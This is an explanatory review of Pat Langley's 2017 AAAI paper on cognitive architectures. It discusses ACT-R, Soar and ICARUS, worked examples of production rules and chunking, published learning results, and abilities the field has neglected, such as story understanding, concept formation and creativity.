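# Pat Langley's "Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures" (AAAI 2017)

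## What the paper is and what it means by a cognitive architecture

A cognitive architecture is a theory, written as a running program, of the parts of a mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have built such programs since the 1970s, hoping to use a single set of mechanisms to explain how people remember, reason, solve problems and learn. Pat Langley reviewed four decades of this work in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, published in the 2017 conference proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), pages 4870–4876.

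AAAI placed the paper among its Senior Member Summary Talks. The Computing Community Consortium (2017), which sponsored part of the following year's senior-member track, described the track as one for established researchers to give a big-picture view, whereas a regular paper may present only one contribution. Langley accordingly reports no new experiment or program, and supports his claims with arguments and the systems he cites.

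Langley had been in the field almost from its start. The bibliography dblp lists his first paper on BACON, a rule-based program that discovers empirical laws, under 1977. The biography printed with his later talk *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* names him as founding editor of the journals *Machine Learning* (1986) and *Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2012). He also helped develop ICARUS, one of his three main example architectures, so part of what he reviews is his own work.

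### Why build a whole mind

Langley writes that most AI research is analytic, meaning that researchers study one facet of intelligence closely, usually in isolation. A smaller, synthetic movement tries to find out how the facets interact. Langley thinks AI needs synthetic research because analytic work alone might produce programs that outperform people in narrow areas but never an agent with as wide a range of abilities as a person.

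The whole program therefore assumes that integration is the goal. Langley takes this idea from Allen Newell, a founder of AI, whose 1990 book called for "unified theories of cognition", and he compares it to physicists' search for one theory that covers all known laws. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since most AI researchers want to build things and physicists want to explain observations. But he argues that a system with the full range of human intelligence would have to reproduce all the major phenomena that go with it. How much psychology this brings in depends on what counts as a major phenomenon. A machine could do everything people do without making their mistakes or taking as long, so the argument works best if "phenomena" means abilities. Langley himself leaves the fitting of human error rates and reaction times to psychologists.

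### The definition, and the systems it leaves out

For Langley, a cognitive architecture specifies the aspects of cognition that its designers assume are constant over time and across domains. These include the memories and the form in which each memory stores its elements, but not the contents, which change with experience and with the mind's own processing. Learning French, for example, changes the contents of a person's memory but not the architecture. Langley compares a cognitive architecture to the architecture of a building, which includes the floors, rooms and doors but not the tables, chairs and people.

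For Langley, a cognitive architecture makes strong assumptions about how a mind represents things and what mechanisms operate on those representations. Most of these assumptions come from psychology. The architecture may have distinct modules, but they usually read and change the same memories. It also comes with a programming language whose syntax reflects these assumptions. A software architecture, by contrast, places few constraints on what happens inside each component. Langley thinks many systems called "cognitive architectures" do not qualify. By these criteria, a robot whose makers have connected a vision program to an unrelated planner has a software architecture.

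These criteria go further than the definition. The idea of a fixed mental structure doesn't require shared memories, let alone a programming language, so a reader who accepts only the definition will count more systems as architectures than Langley does and may judge the field's record differently. Still, requiring a working language has some merit, because programmers have to settle the details of an architecture's definition before anything will run. Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, complained that the definition of ACT-R, the best-known architecture in psychology, was scattered over many articles and books, and that important parts varied from one to another without explanation.

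### Five shared assumptions

Langley finds five assumptions recurring across the literature, two of which concern memory. The first is that architectures separate short-term memory, usually called working memory, from long-term memory. Working memory holds the agent's current beliefs and goals and changes from moment to moment, while long-term memory holds stable knowledge that changes slowly through learning. The second is that both memories consist of separate symbolic structures, or elements, that each represent a relation. For example, an element would record that 7 is the upper digit of the ones column, rather than just "7". Elements may contain numbers, and because they share symbols, several together can describe a larger situation.

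The other three concern processing:

- **Relational pattern matching.** Before an architecture can use its long-term knowledge it must find the relevant piece. It does so by comparing patterns in long-term memory with the contents of working memory. The patterns contain variables, and a pattern matches when every variable can take a value consistently.
- **Recognize-act cycles.** The system matches its knowledge against working memory, chooses among the matches and carries out the choice, then starts again. The choosing step is known as conflict resolution.
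- **Composition of new structures.** What one cycle adds to working memory lets other knowledge match on the next, so that long chains of thought grow out of small steps. Learning, too, builds new rules or skills from existing ones.

Choi (2017), in *ICARUS' Implications for the Standard Model of Mind*, lists the same five points, in almost the same words, as what ICARUS shares with ACT-R and Soar. But Choi is Langley's co-author on ICARUS, so this is hardly independent evidence that the list is common ground. Laird (2022), the main developer of Soar, provides better evidence in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. He compared the two systems memory by memory and found the same core in both: a basic cycle, a fixed set of components, symbolic structures in the memories, and rule-like knowledge that tests and changes working memory. He also found real differences. For example, ACT-R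 confines working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, whereas Soar does not limit its size.

Langley ties the assumptions to one level of analysis, that of thinking that lasts from seconds to minutes and consists of basic operations of roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds each. At that scale, people seem to search long-term memory in parallel, or at least very fast, and then carry out only one or a few operations at a time.

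### A worked example: 27 + 15

The most common way to write down long-term knowledge of this kind is as a production rule, a condition-action pair. When the conditions match the contents of working memory, the system may carry out the action, or "fire" the rule. Whitehill gives six such rules for multi-digit addition. The seven below adapt them to show each step.

- *Begin*: if the goal is to add two numbers and work has not started, turn to the ones column.
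- *Recall*: if the current column has no sum yet, fetch the sum of its two digits from the store of known facts.
- *Count*: if the current column has no sum yet, find it by counting up from the larger digit.
- *Carry*: if the column's sum is 10 or more and no carry is waiting, write the last digit, note a carry of 1 and move one column left.
- *Add carry*: if the column has a sum and a carry is waiting, add the carry to the sum and erase the carry.
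- *Write*: if the column's sum is below 10 and no carry is waiting, write it and move one column left.
- *Stop*: if no column remains, mark the goal as met.

The goal, to add 27 and 15, stays in working memory throughout. The rest changes as follows.

| Cycle | Working memory at the start of the cycle | Rules that match | What the fired rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work not started | *Begin* | Turns to the ones column |
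| 2 | Ones column: 7 and 5, no sum | *Recall*, *Count* | *Recall* fetches 12 |
| 3 | Ones column: 7 and 5, sum 12 | *Carry* | Writes 2, notes a carry of 1, moves to the tens column |
| 4 | Tens column: 2 and 1, no sum; carry 1; written so far: 2 | *Recall*, *Count* | *Recall* fetches 3 |
| 5 | Tens column: sum 3; carry 1; written so far: 2 | *Add carry* | Changes the sum to 4, erases the carry |
| 6 | Tens column: sum 4; written so far: 2 | *Write* | Writes 4, moves left |
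| 7 | No column remains; written: 42 | *Stop* | Marks the goal as met |

*Recall* fires twice, with its variables bound first to 7 and 5, then to 2 and 1. These variables let the same rule work for any column. Each firing produces what the next rule needs, and this chain yields the answer, 42, which no rule contains.

In cycle 2, two rules match, and architectures differ in how they choose between them. In the 1990s version of ACT-R that Whitehill explains, each matching rule has an expected value, V = pG − C, where G is the worth of reaching the goal, p is the probability of reaching it if this rule fires, and C is the expected cost. Suppose that finishing the sum is worth 20. For an adult, recall might succeed with probability 0.95 and have a C of 1, which gives 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18. Counting might be a little more reliable, at 0.98, but have a C of 5, which gives 14.6, so *Recall* wins.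 For a child who has not yet learned the addition table, recall might succeed only 60 percent of the time, which lowers its value to 11, so the child counts. The adult and the child have the same architecture with different contents.

Seven cycles at 50 to 100 milliseconds each take 350 to 700 milliseconds. Laird estimates that selecting and applying one deliberate act takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behavior. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, used about 100 milliseconds per rule to account for how long college students looked at each symbol of an equation such as X + 4 + 3 = 13. The students spent around 400 milliseconds on each early symbol, and Anderson attributed 300 of those to seeing and encoding it. The cycle times cover only thinking, so reading the four digits of 27 and 15 at 300 milliseconds per digit would add 1.2 seconds, well over half the total before any writing.

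None of this needs built-in arithmetic. Laird's *Arithmetic* agent for Soar adds and subtracts three-column numbers by manipulating symbols. It looks up single-digit facts in a table and uses mathematical functions only to check its answers.

### ACT-R, Soar and ICARUS

The three architectures that Langley describes first all combine inference, routine activity, goal-directed problem solving and the learning of new structures.

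John Anderson developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, mainly to explain the results of psychological experiments. It has a procedural memory of production rules (knowledge of how to do things) and a declarative memory of facts. Its retrieval of a fact depends partly on the fact's activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the system has used that fact.

Soar, created by Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, treats thinking as a search through a problem's possible states, and its developers aim mainly to build general AI agents. Its rules fire in parallel to propose and compare operators, and Soar then applies one. When its knowledge does not settle the choice, Soar sets up a subgoal to resolve it, and a mechanism called chunking can store the result as a new rule.

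ICARUS separates concepts, which describe kinds of situations, from skills, which describe ways of reaching goals, and arranges both in hierarchies. It ties its symbols to perception and action and learns new skills from the problems it solves.

The example also shows the two kinds of learning that Langley distinguishes. Structural learning creates new rules, skills or concepts, often from very few experiences. ACT-R does this by merging rules that fire in sequence. From cycles 2 and 3 it could form this rule: if the column holds 7 and 5 and no carry is waiting, write 2, note a carry of 1 and move left. With that rule the sum takes six cycles, and the system no longer looks up 7 + 5. Statistical learning adjusts numbers gradually over many experiences, as when ACT-R revises its estimate of how useful a rule is.

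The two work together and can be hard to separate in practice. Laird explains that a newly merged rule in ACT-R starts with a low estimated usefulness, which rises a little each time the system forms the rule again. The new rule displaces the rules it came from only after enough repetitions. Soar can use a new rule immediately, but when Laird's group tried to model closely how people learn procedures, they had to change Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it. Fast structural learning may therefore describe how the architecture works better than it describes how people learn.

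Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom drew on the overlap between such systems to develop what is now called the Common Model of Cognition, which they first published in 2017 as the "standard model of the mind". *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) defines it as an evolving community consensus on what an architecture for humanlike cognition must contain. Its proponents do not offer it as an architecture in the traditional sense. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) describes it as abstract, "radically incomplete" and not directly executable. ACT-R and Soar remain its usual representatives, and researchers still work with both, as in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026).

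### The case Langley makes

On this basis, Langley argues that the field has made substantial progress, which he traces through five advances, from combining symbols with numbers to keeping separate memories for facts and for past experiences. He also argues that it has neglected much of what people can do, including understanding stories, forming new concepts, creativity, emotion and managing their own goals. He says the field can treat perception and movement, statistical learning and neuroscience as peripheral, because he thinks they reveal little about intelligence itself.

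Langley leaves open whether the neglected abilities require changes to existing architectures or only new knowledge for them to run. He expects that at least some will require changes, but he thinks researchers can settle the question only by trying to build the abilities in.

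## Built systems and surveys as evidence of progress

Langley's evidence for progress is mostly a list of programs. For each of the five advances, he names architectures that have an ability the earliest ones lacked. These examples show that an architecture can have the ability, but judging how far it goes requires looking at what the programs did and how much their programmers did for them.

### Numbers attached to symbols

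The production systems of the 1970s, such as PSG and OPS2, used hardly any numbers apart from the order of the rules and the recency of elements in working memory. Langley says this was because AI and cognitive psychology were still setting themselves apart from behaviorism and associationism, which had relied on numbers. By 1982 John Anderson's ACT, the forerunner of ACT-R, gave each rule a strength and each element in working memory an activation, and both helped determine which rule fired. ACT-R later recast such numbers as probabilities and costs, as in the addition example.

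Soar added this later. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) explains that a Soar rule can now attach a number to an operator, which is the future reward the agent can expect from choosing it. Reinforcement learning revises the number as rewards come in. Soar uses these numbers only when its other knowledge leaves the choice open. A programmer can therefore forbid a robot to hit things from the start, whereas a program that learned only from reward might need a few collisions first. The robot can still learn by experience whether to approach an object quickly or slowly.

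### Learning procedures

The first production systems also had a fixed set of rules. Researchers used them to model successive stages in children's development, and this led to programs that added to or changed their own rules. Langley calls procedural learning one of the field's clear successes.

Soar uses chunking. Suppose a robot in a hallway has to reach the kitchen and can enter the office or the dining room, but has no rule for choosing between them.

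1. *Impasse.* Soar's rules propose both moves, but nothing in its knowledge favors either, so it cannot choose.
2. *Substate.* Soar creates a second state in working memory, linked to the original one. There the robot can work on the choice without disturbing anything else.
3. *Reasoning.* The robot simulates each move. The dining room has a door to the kitchen and the office does not.
4. *Result.* The robot adds a preference for the dining room to the original state, which settles the choice.
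5. *Back-tracing.* Soar finds the rule that produced the preference and the elements which that rule tested. It saves those that belong to the original state, such as the goal of reaching the kitchen. Other elements, such as the robot's simulated position in the dining room, existed only in the substate. Soar traces these back to the rules that made them, and continues until only elements of the original state remain.
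6. *New rule.* The saved elements become the conditions and the preference becomes the action: if the goal is to reach a certain room, and a proposed move leads to a room with a door to it, prefer that move.

In a similar situation, the new rule fires immediately, so the robot no longer has to simulate anything. Chunking compiles whatever reasoning took place in the substate, so it can produce rules for proposing actions, choosing among them or carrying them out. But the rule will repeat any mistakes in that reasoning. If the robot's simulation ignored locked doors, the rule will ignore them too.

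Soar does not use chunking when numeric preferences decided a step in the substate, because the same reasoning might come out differently another time. Two of the five advances on Langley's list therefore partly conflict in Soar. Laird plans to let Soar keep the rules chunking would form in these cases once enough experience has shown them to be reliable.

PRODIGY, a planning architecture whose main development ended in the late 1990s, learned from failures as well as successes. *Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) describes how it analyzed each attempt at a problem and proved why the attempt had worked or failed. PRODIGY then created control rules that favored the choices behind a success or opposed those behind a failure. It collected statistics and kept only the rules that made problem solving more efficient over time. It needed this step because a program that keeps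 adding rules has more alternatives to consider and can become slower.

ICARUS learns skills that it can carry out directly. Langley and Choi (2006), in *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving*, measured this learning in the Blocks World, a simulated table on which a hand moves one block at a time. In one problem, block C sits on B, B sits on A, and the goal is to clear A. Lifting B off A would achieve this, but ICARUS can lift B only if B is clear and the hand is empty. It therefore takes C off B, puts C on the table to empty the hand, and lifts B. From this one solution it stores four skills, one for each goal or subgoal it achieved. Clearing a block was both the main goal and a subgoal, so the skill for clearing a block calls itself and works on a stack of any height.

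Langley and Choi then gave ICARUS sixty problems in order of size, ten at each of six sizes from 5 to 30 blocks, with learning switched on or off. They repeated this 200 times with the problems of each size in a different order. ICARUS could make up to five attempts at a problem, each of at most 50 cycles. Four of the six sizes show the pattern:

| Blocks | Solved, learning on | Solved, learning off | Cycles, on | Cycles, off | CPU seconds, on | CPU seconds, off |
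|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 21 | 53 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 85.7% | 14 | 85 | 7 | 41 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 86.3% | 10 | 92 | 16 | 149 |
| 30 | 99.5% | 82.6% | 12 | 96 | 41 | 344 |

With learning, problems with 30 blocks took fewer cycles than those with 5, because by then ICARUS had the skills it needed. The figures without learning understate the difference, since the program left some of the hardest problems unsolved. Even with learning, computing time rose tenfold. Langley and Choi attribute this to the time needed to match against more objects, and regard it as a problem with the architecture rather than with how it learns skills.

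Results in other domains were more mixed. In the card game FreeCell, learning raised the share of 24-card deals solved from around 50 percent to about 80 percent. It made little difference on 20-card deals, which often required moves that had not come up in smaller ones. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the learned skills worked only about half the time. In the other runs, the system tried to move the smallest disk to the wrong peg.

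The Blocks World experiment compares ICARUS only with itself, so it shows that the learning helps but not that it beats other methods. Langley and Choi also gave ICARUS considerable help by writing nine concepts and four basic skills for the domain, plus a concept for each of the four kinds of goal. The program learned how to combine these, but it did not have to learn concepts such as what a clear block is.

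### Larger units of knowledge

Langley includes "large-scale structures" among the advances, meaning that each element of knowledge holds more content, not that systems have more data or computing power. A production rule usually covers one small step. In the 1970s other researchers proposed bigger units, such as scripts, which describe a whole familiar course of events, like a meal in a restaurant. An ICARUS skill is also bigger than a typical rule, since it lists several subgoals in order. An extension of PRODIGY went further and stored whole solutions, with their justifications, to guide its search on similar problems. By Laird's account, some Soar agents hold millions of rules, facts or episodes, but Langley is referring to the size of each element rather than the number of elements.

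Langley argues that both systems kept the flexibility of production rules, and that larger units are therefore workable. This advance has the least support of the five, since he gives only two examples, one from his own architecture, and acknowledges that the approach is still uncommon.

### Robots and simulated pilots

Early architectures dealt with purely mental tasks. Robo-Soar, which Laird and colleagues described in 1991, connected Soar to sensors and a robot's moving parts. ACT-R/E, a 2013 version of ACT-R, controlled a robot that worked with people on joint tasks and kept at least a limited model of their beliefs and goals. Langley concedes that in both cases the developers added modules that were arguably not part of the core theories. Although ICARUS is tied to perception and action, it also lacks a theory of how the senses and muscles work. A robot's success can therefore be evidence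 for the added modules as much as for the architecture.

The largest demonstration he cites took place in simulation. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar, a rule-based program that could carry out most of the missions the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. It had to follow its plans in real time while keeping track of the situation, coordinating with people and other simulated forces, and accepting new orders in flight. It flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise for 48 hours without a break.

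Jones and colleagues present the innovation as mainly one of scale and integration. The exercise supports this convincingly, since a program whose abilities interfered with one another would hardly have lasted two days. The exercise is weaker evidence about Soar itself. A comparison with a program built for the same missions by ordinary software methods would help separate the architecture's contribution from that of the rules its developers gave it. The aircraft were also simulated, so TacAir-Soar never had to interpret a camera image.

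### Separate memories for facts and experiences

The first architectures stored all long-term knowledge as production rules, including plain facts, and Langley calls the results awkward. ACT had a separate declarative memory from the beginning, and Soar eventually added one too. Laird says that keeping facts out of working memory saves time, because the more it contains, the longer Soar takes to match its rules. A Soar agent instead puts a partial description, such as a room with a trash can in it, into a buffer and gets back the fact that fits best. Soar ranks facts by activation, as ACT-R does, and a fact's activation rises when it is linked to something in working memory. If the agent has been dealing with a river, "bank" is more likely to bring back the side of a river than a place that holds money.

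Soar's episodic memory stores a snapshot of the agent's situation at the end of every decision. To save space, it records only what has changed. The agent can retrieve an episode from a partial description and then step forwards or backwards through neighbouring episodes. A robot that has to fetch an object can look up where it last saw the object. PRODIGY and a smaller architecture, EUREKA, had stored episodes before, but only successes and failures, which they used as analogies when solving problems.

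An agent that James Boggs built in Soar shows the architecture's memories working together. It is told to imagine the word "WOW" and turn it upside down, which produces "MOM", and then to say when it last saw that person's sister. The agent retrieves the aunt's identity from its declarative memory, which stores facts, and their most recent meeting from its episodic memory, while its rules interpret the instructions and start each retrieval. Learning is less even across these memories, because Soar records episodes automatically but adds new facts only when a programmer loads them or the agent deliberately stores them.

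### From examples to breadth

Laird has rated Soar on fifteen capabilities that he thinks a humanlike agent needs. He gives it a "yes" on eight, a "partial" on five and a "no" on two, which are a sense of self and common sense. In 1990 Allen Newell gave Soar a "yes" for learning from experience. Laird lowers this to "partial" because programmers must design an agent with learning in mind and no agent learns new tasks from scratch. He cautions that researchers tend to take a few examples of a capability as proof that it will work on any task, and that a harsher judge might reduce many of the eight "yes" ratings to "partial". After forty years of work on Soar, he writes, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing." The same doubt applies to Langley's list, which also uses examples as evidence of general abilities.

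A survey can at least show whether the examples come from more than a few laboratories. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, a 2016 preprint whose final version appeared in 2020, Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that around 300 architectures existed. They gathered 195 from earlier surveys and online sources, and kept the 84 that had a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. They found more than 900 projects that used these 84. They counted 49 of them as active, but an architecture needed only a publication, code change or website update within the past year to qualify.

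The field is bigger than the handful of systems Langley discusses. But the survey cannot be used to estimate how often attempts fail, because it excludes architectures without an application. It is also broader than Langley's definition, because it includes architectures that model cognition at the level of neurons.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most architectures begun after 2000 are hybrids. This seems to confirm the first of Langley's advances, but they define "hybrid" differently than he does. They mainly divide architectures into symbolic and connectionist systems, with hybrids combining the two, and they mention ACT-R and Soar as examples of symbolic manipulation. Langley calls an architecture hybrid if numbers guide its use of symbols, as they do in ACT-R and Soar.

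A more serious difficulty with counting abilities is that, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos admit, publications often do not make clear whether an ability belongs to the architecture or was built for one application. They therefore credit the architecture with everything that its agents have done. Their example is Rosie, a Soar agent that learns tasks from instruction and can perceive the physical world through sensors, although Soar has no such perceptual system of its own. This is the same worry that Langley raises about robots, and it affects the whole survey.

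### How to judge an architecture

Langley's 2017 paper has no section on evaluation, but he had dealt with the subject eight years earlier. Langley and colleagues proposed several criteria, nearly all of them matters of degree:

- *Generality* is the range of environments in which an architecture supports intelligent behavior. *Versatility* is how little effort it takes to build systems for them, and *taskability* is how many different tasks a system can do on command.
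- *Rationality* is how often an agent's actions serve its goals, given what it knows. Where some numeric measure of success exists, one can also ask how close the agent comes to the best possible result with its limited resources.
- *Efficiency* is the time and memory a system needs, and *scalability* is how little these grow with harder tasks or more knowledge.
- *Reactivity* is how quickly an agent responds to unexpected events. *Persistence* is how well it keeps to its goals in spite of them.
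- *Improvability* is how much better it gets when programmers add knowledge or when it learns from experience.

By these standards, the ICARUS experiment is good evidence of improvability, but it also shows a weakness in scalability. TacAir-Soar did well on taskability, and its two days of flying suggest persistence. Neither demonstration measures versatility, which would require a record of how long the programmers worked. Versatility may be the most important criterion here, because programmers could build a competent pilot in almost any programming language if they wrote enough knowledge by hand.

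The case for cognitive architectures depends on integration, since an architecture's modules are supposed to achieve more through close interaction than they would as separate parts. Langley and his two colleagues leave out evidence of this benefit, and say that such claims are hard to test and that even qualitative evidence for them is rare. If integration is the reason for building a whole mind, this lack of evidence is a larger gap than any missing ability.

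### The comparison with language models

Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, returned to the problem once there was a rival. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, compared cognitive architectures with generative neural networks, above all language models. He judged each approach twice, first by its fixed structure alone and then as a complete system, with all the knowledge, skills or learned parameter values that it needs in order to act. On most criteria the advantage changes sides between the two levels:

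| Criterion | Architecture alone | Complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: agreement with the behavior a theory is about | Hard to judge for either | Generative systems are easier to test broadly |
| Lawfulness: coherence and general principles | Generative | Cognitive |
| Usability: completeness, clarity and feasible computation | Generative overall, though cognitive architectures are more complete | Cognitive overall, though generative systems are more complete |
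| Beauty: clarity, and wide coverage from few mechanisms | Generative is clearer, cognitive covers more | Cognitive is clearer, generative covers more |
| Comprehensiveness: coverage of the whole mind | Cognitive | Generative |

The last row matters most for Langley's list. Rosenbloom thinks cognitive architectures have a richer set of memories, kinds of learning and ways of reasoning, and Langley's five advances mostly add to that set. But the systems built on these architectures usually contain little knowledge, much of it written by hand, so each covers a narrow range of tasks. A language model has a simpler structure but has learned a vast amount of content. Rosenbloom also says that generative architectures lack deliberate reasoning, which best describes the network on its own. He grants that reinforcement learning and step-by-step prompting supply some of it, and developers now often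 train language models to reason at length before they answer.

The same contrast explains why shared benchmarks suit language models better. Any two language models are broad enough to take the same test, so their scores can be compared. Each cognitive architecture is incomplete in a different way, so one may be unable to attempt a test that another can. Rosenbloom sees this as a key reason why decades of effort have produced essentially no useful benchmark for cognitive architectures. He thinks the cognitive systems closest to a language model in breadth are those that include one as a module.

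## Five neglected abilities: the paper's arguments and later models

The second half of Langley's paper covers five groups of abilities that few architectures attempt, from understanding stories to having a personality. He attributes this neglect partly to the history of production systems, which grew out of theories of problem solving combined with the behaviorist idea of stimulus and response. Their designers therefore thought mainly about what an agent should do next.

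Researchers have since worked on all five, though often only by proposing designs that nobody has yet tested.

### Understanding a story

Langley gives the example of a two-sentence story in which John wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. Most readers infer a threat, although the story doesn't mention one. To do so, they have to know who decides on pay and work out what John thinks his boss believes and wants.

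An architecture might try to reach the same conclusion with a rule for recognizing blackmail. Here is one possible version, in which X, Y and Z stand for any three people:

| Condition of the rule | In John's case | In the story? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. X wants something | John wants a raise | Stated |
| 2. Y can grant it | His boss can raise his pay | Missing |
| 3. Y has misled Z | She told her husband she was working late, but went elsewhere | Stated |
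| 4. X tells Y that he knows the truth | John tells her he knows where she went | Stated |
| 5. Y wants to keep the truth from Z | She doesn't want her husband to find out | Missing |

If all five conditions hold, the rule concludes that X is threatening to tell Z unless Y gives him what he wants.

A traditional production system fires a rule only if every condition matches something in working memory. Here only three do, so the system concludes nothing. Langley points out that such a system could represent the story but has no way to reason from partial information.

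People seem to use abduction, which means assuming unstated facts because they would explain what was observed. An abductive system would match the three stated conditions, check that nothing it knows contradicts the other two, and tentatively assume them. It would also need to compare rival explanations. Blackmail is a better explanation than the boss being out planning a surprise party for her husband and John wanting to help, because the second requires more assumptions and leaves the raise unexplained. If the next sentence mentions a birthday cake, the system should drop its blackmail assumptions.

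A programmer could try to avoid all this by adding ordinary rules, for example that bosses can usually grant raises and that people who lie to their spouses want to keep the truth from them. The blackmail rule would then fire as usual, but the added rules would also fire in every other story with a boss or a lie, and the system would treat the resulting guesses as facts. An abductive system makes a guess only when it helps explain something.

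Langley concludes that architectures need some form of partial matching. Partial matching can't be the whole solution, because a system that accepted any three of the five conditions would still detect blackmail in a version of the story where the husband already knew everything. Langley suggests analogy as one option, as in Kenneth Forbus's architecture Companions. Companions uses a program called the Structure Mapping Engine (SME), which lines up the matching facts of two situations and proposes that other facts about one may also hold for the other. Given a complete earlier case of blackmail, SME could propose the two conditions missing from John's story.

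Hough, Larue and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Cognitive Model Framework for Analogical Reasoning*, connected SME to ACT-R and demonstrated the combination, aiming to give ACT-R a psychologically plausible way to draw analogies. This is the kind of mechanism Langley had in mind, but understanding John's story would also require finding the right earlier case and keeping track of what three people believe.

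### Forming new concepts

To recognize blackmail, a system needs the concept of blackmail, but architectures have rarely learned their own concepts. Roger Schank, an AI researcher who studied how people understand stories, used the term "dynamic memory" for a memory that forms and reorganizes its own concepts from experience. Langley thinks Schank's framework was arguably a cognitive architecture, although it lacked a programming language and a well-specified interpreter.

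The kind of learning that architectures have succeeded at does not produce such concepts. In the addition example, ACT-R could merge two rules into one that responds directly to a column with 7 and 5 in it. But every symbol in the new rule, such as "column" or "carry", would come from the old ones. The system would add faster but gain no concept that it could use elsewhere. To form the concept of a "carrying pair", meaning two digits that add up to 10 or more, ACT-R would need a new symbol and a description of which pairs count. Other rules, such as one for estimating sums, could then use the concept.

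Langley cites two attempts by his own group. One was a 1991 design for ICARUS based on a dynamic memory, which the group never fully implemented. The other was a 2012 version of ICARUS that could define new terms.

Mohan, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing an Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model*, built and tested a more ambitious system. Their agent, AILEEN, runs on Soar and learns from a trainer who places objects on a simulated table and describes them. It might learn the word "red" as follows:

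1. The trainer shows AILEEN a cylinder and calls it a "red cylinder". AILEEN doesn't know the word "red", so it fails to interpret the phrase.
2. This failure leads AILEEN to create a new symbol, link it to the word and store the object's color and shape as an example.
3. Later the trainer shows it a red cube. SME lines up the two examples. Both have the same color, so the concept memory gives that fact a probability of 1. "Cylinder" and "cube" each apply to one example in two, so they get 0.5.
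4. Only facts with a probability above 0.6 count as part of the concept. The shapes drop out and the color remains.

The first experiment used 20 objects combining five colors and four shapes. After every lesson, AILEEN took two exams of five questions each. One tested whether it could recognize a described object, sometimes among up to three others, and the other tested whether it could tell that nothing on the table fitted the description. Over ten trials, AILEEN's average score on the first exam was perfect by lesson 15, and its average on the second did not fall as it learned. It then learned four spatial relations, such as "left of", and how to move one object to a given side of another. Its scores on these tasks stayed below perfect, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to the simulation, where objects placed too close together sometimes moved.

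AILEEN's perfect score on colors and shapes is weaker evidence of concept learning than its results on spatial relations and movements. Its vision module could already identify all nine colors and shapes with an error rate below 0.1 percent, so the agent only had to learn which word went with which existing category. For spatial relations and movements, it had to build each concept from several facts. Even then, the trainer showed it which examples belonged together by using the same word for them. In *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition*, Mohan and Klenk (2022) state that they assume a benevolent trainer who gives correct information.

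AILEEN also did little of the reorganizing that Schank had in mind. It learned "move left" and "move above" as separate concepts and never formed a general concept of moving that it could combine with any direction. Mohan and Klenk call the work "only a small first step".

### Creativity and the mutilated checkerboard

Langley cites the psychologist Robert Weisberg's argument that scientific discovery and artistic composition are guided search. Most architectures can already solve problems by searching, so if Weisberg is right, creativity might need no new mechanisms. But Langley thinks that how memory stores and retrieves ideas also matters. His evidence is two models of insight, the experience of suddenly seeing a solution. EUREKA combined search with retrieval by spreading activation, which also helps Soar choose between the two senses of "bank". In 2010, Hélie and Sun used another activation-based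 mechanism in CLARION, an architecture that combines rules with neural networks.

Neither model fully explains how people manage to see a problem in new terms. Langley's example is the mutilated checkerboard, a board of 64 squares with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The problem is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another faces an enormous search and never finds a solution. A person may notice that every domino covers one black square and one white one. The missing corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other remain. Since 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each color, they can't cover this board.

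Langley thinks that existing architectures can handle some reformulations, such as ignoring certain details of a problem, but that reorganizing its concepts is harder. The checkerboard problem can require either. If the board is already colored, the solver only needs to ignore the squares' positions and count their colors. A solver given a plain board must first think of coloring it, which adds a distinction that was not in the problem and so again raises the difficulty of forming new concepts.

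Schatz, Jones and Laird (2022), in *Modeling the Remote Associates Test as Retrievals from Semantic Memory*, modeled a task that psychologists often use to study creativity. The test gives people three words and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. *A Systematic Review of Creativity-Related Studies Applying the Remote Associates Test* gives the example of "blood", "music" and "cheese", whose answer is "blue". Schatz and colleagues support the theory that the test measures how well a person retrieves relevant associations from long-term memory. In the simplest version of this account, each of the three words makes its associates easier to recall, so all three aid recall of "blue" but only "blood" aids recall of "pressure".

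According to the review, researchers still dispute what kind of creativity the test measures, though they generally class it as convergent thinking, the search for a single correct answer. People who do well on it also tend to do well on typical insight problems, so retrieval may well contribute to insight. But the solver never has to restate the question, so a retrieval model can explain how people solve the test without explaining how anyone thinks of coloring a plain board.

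### Emotion and metacognition

Langley considers emotions relevant to an architecture for reasoning, citing Herbert Simon's 1967 argument that they help control attention. Architectures already need a way to choose among possible mental actions, so an emotion could work by changing that choice.

Langley also suggests where some emotions come from. Relief and disappointment arise when an agent has a particular combination of goals, expectations and beliefs. Two moments from a chess game show the idea:

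| Emotion | Goal | What the player expected | What the player now believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | Win the game | To win | The game is lost |
| Relief | Keep the queen | To lose her | The queen is safe |

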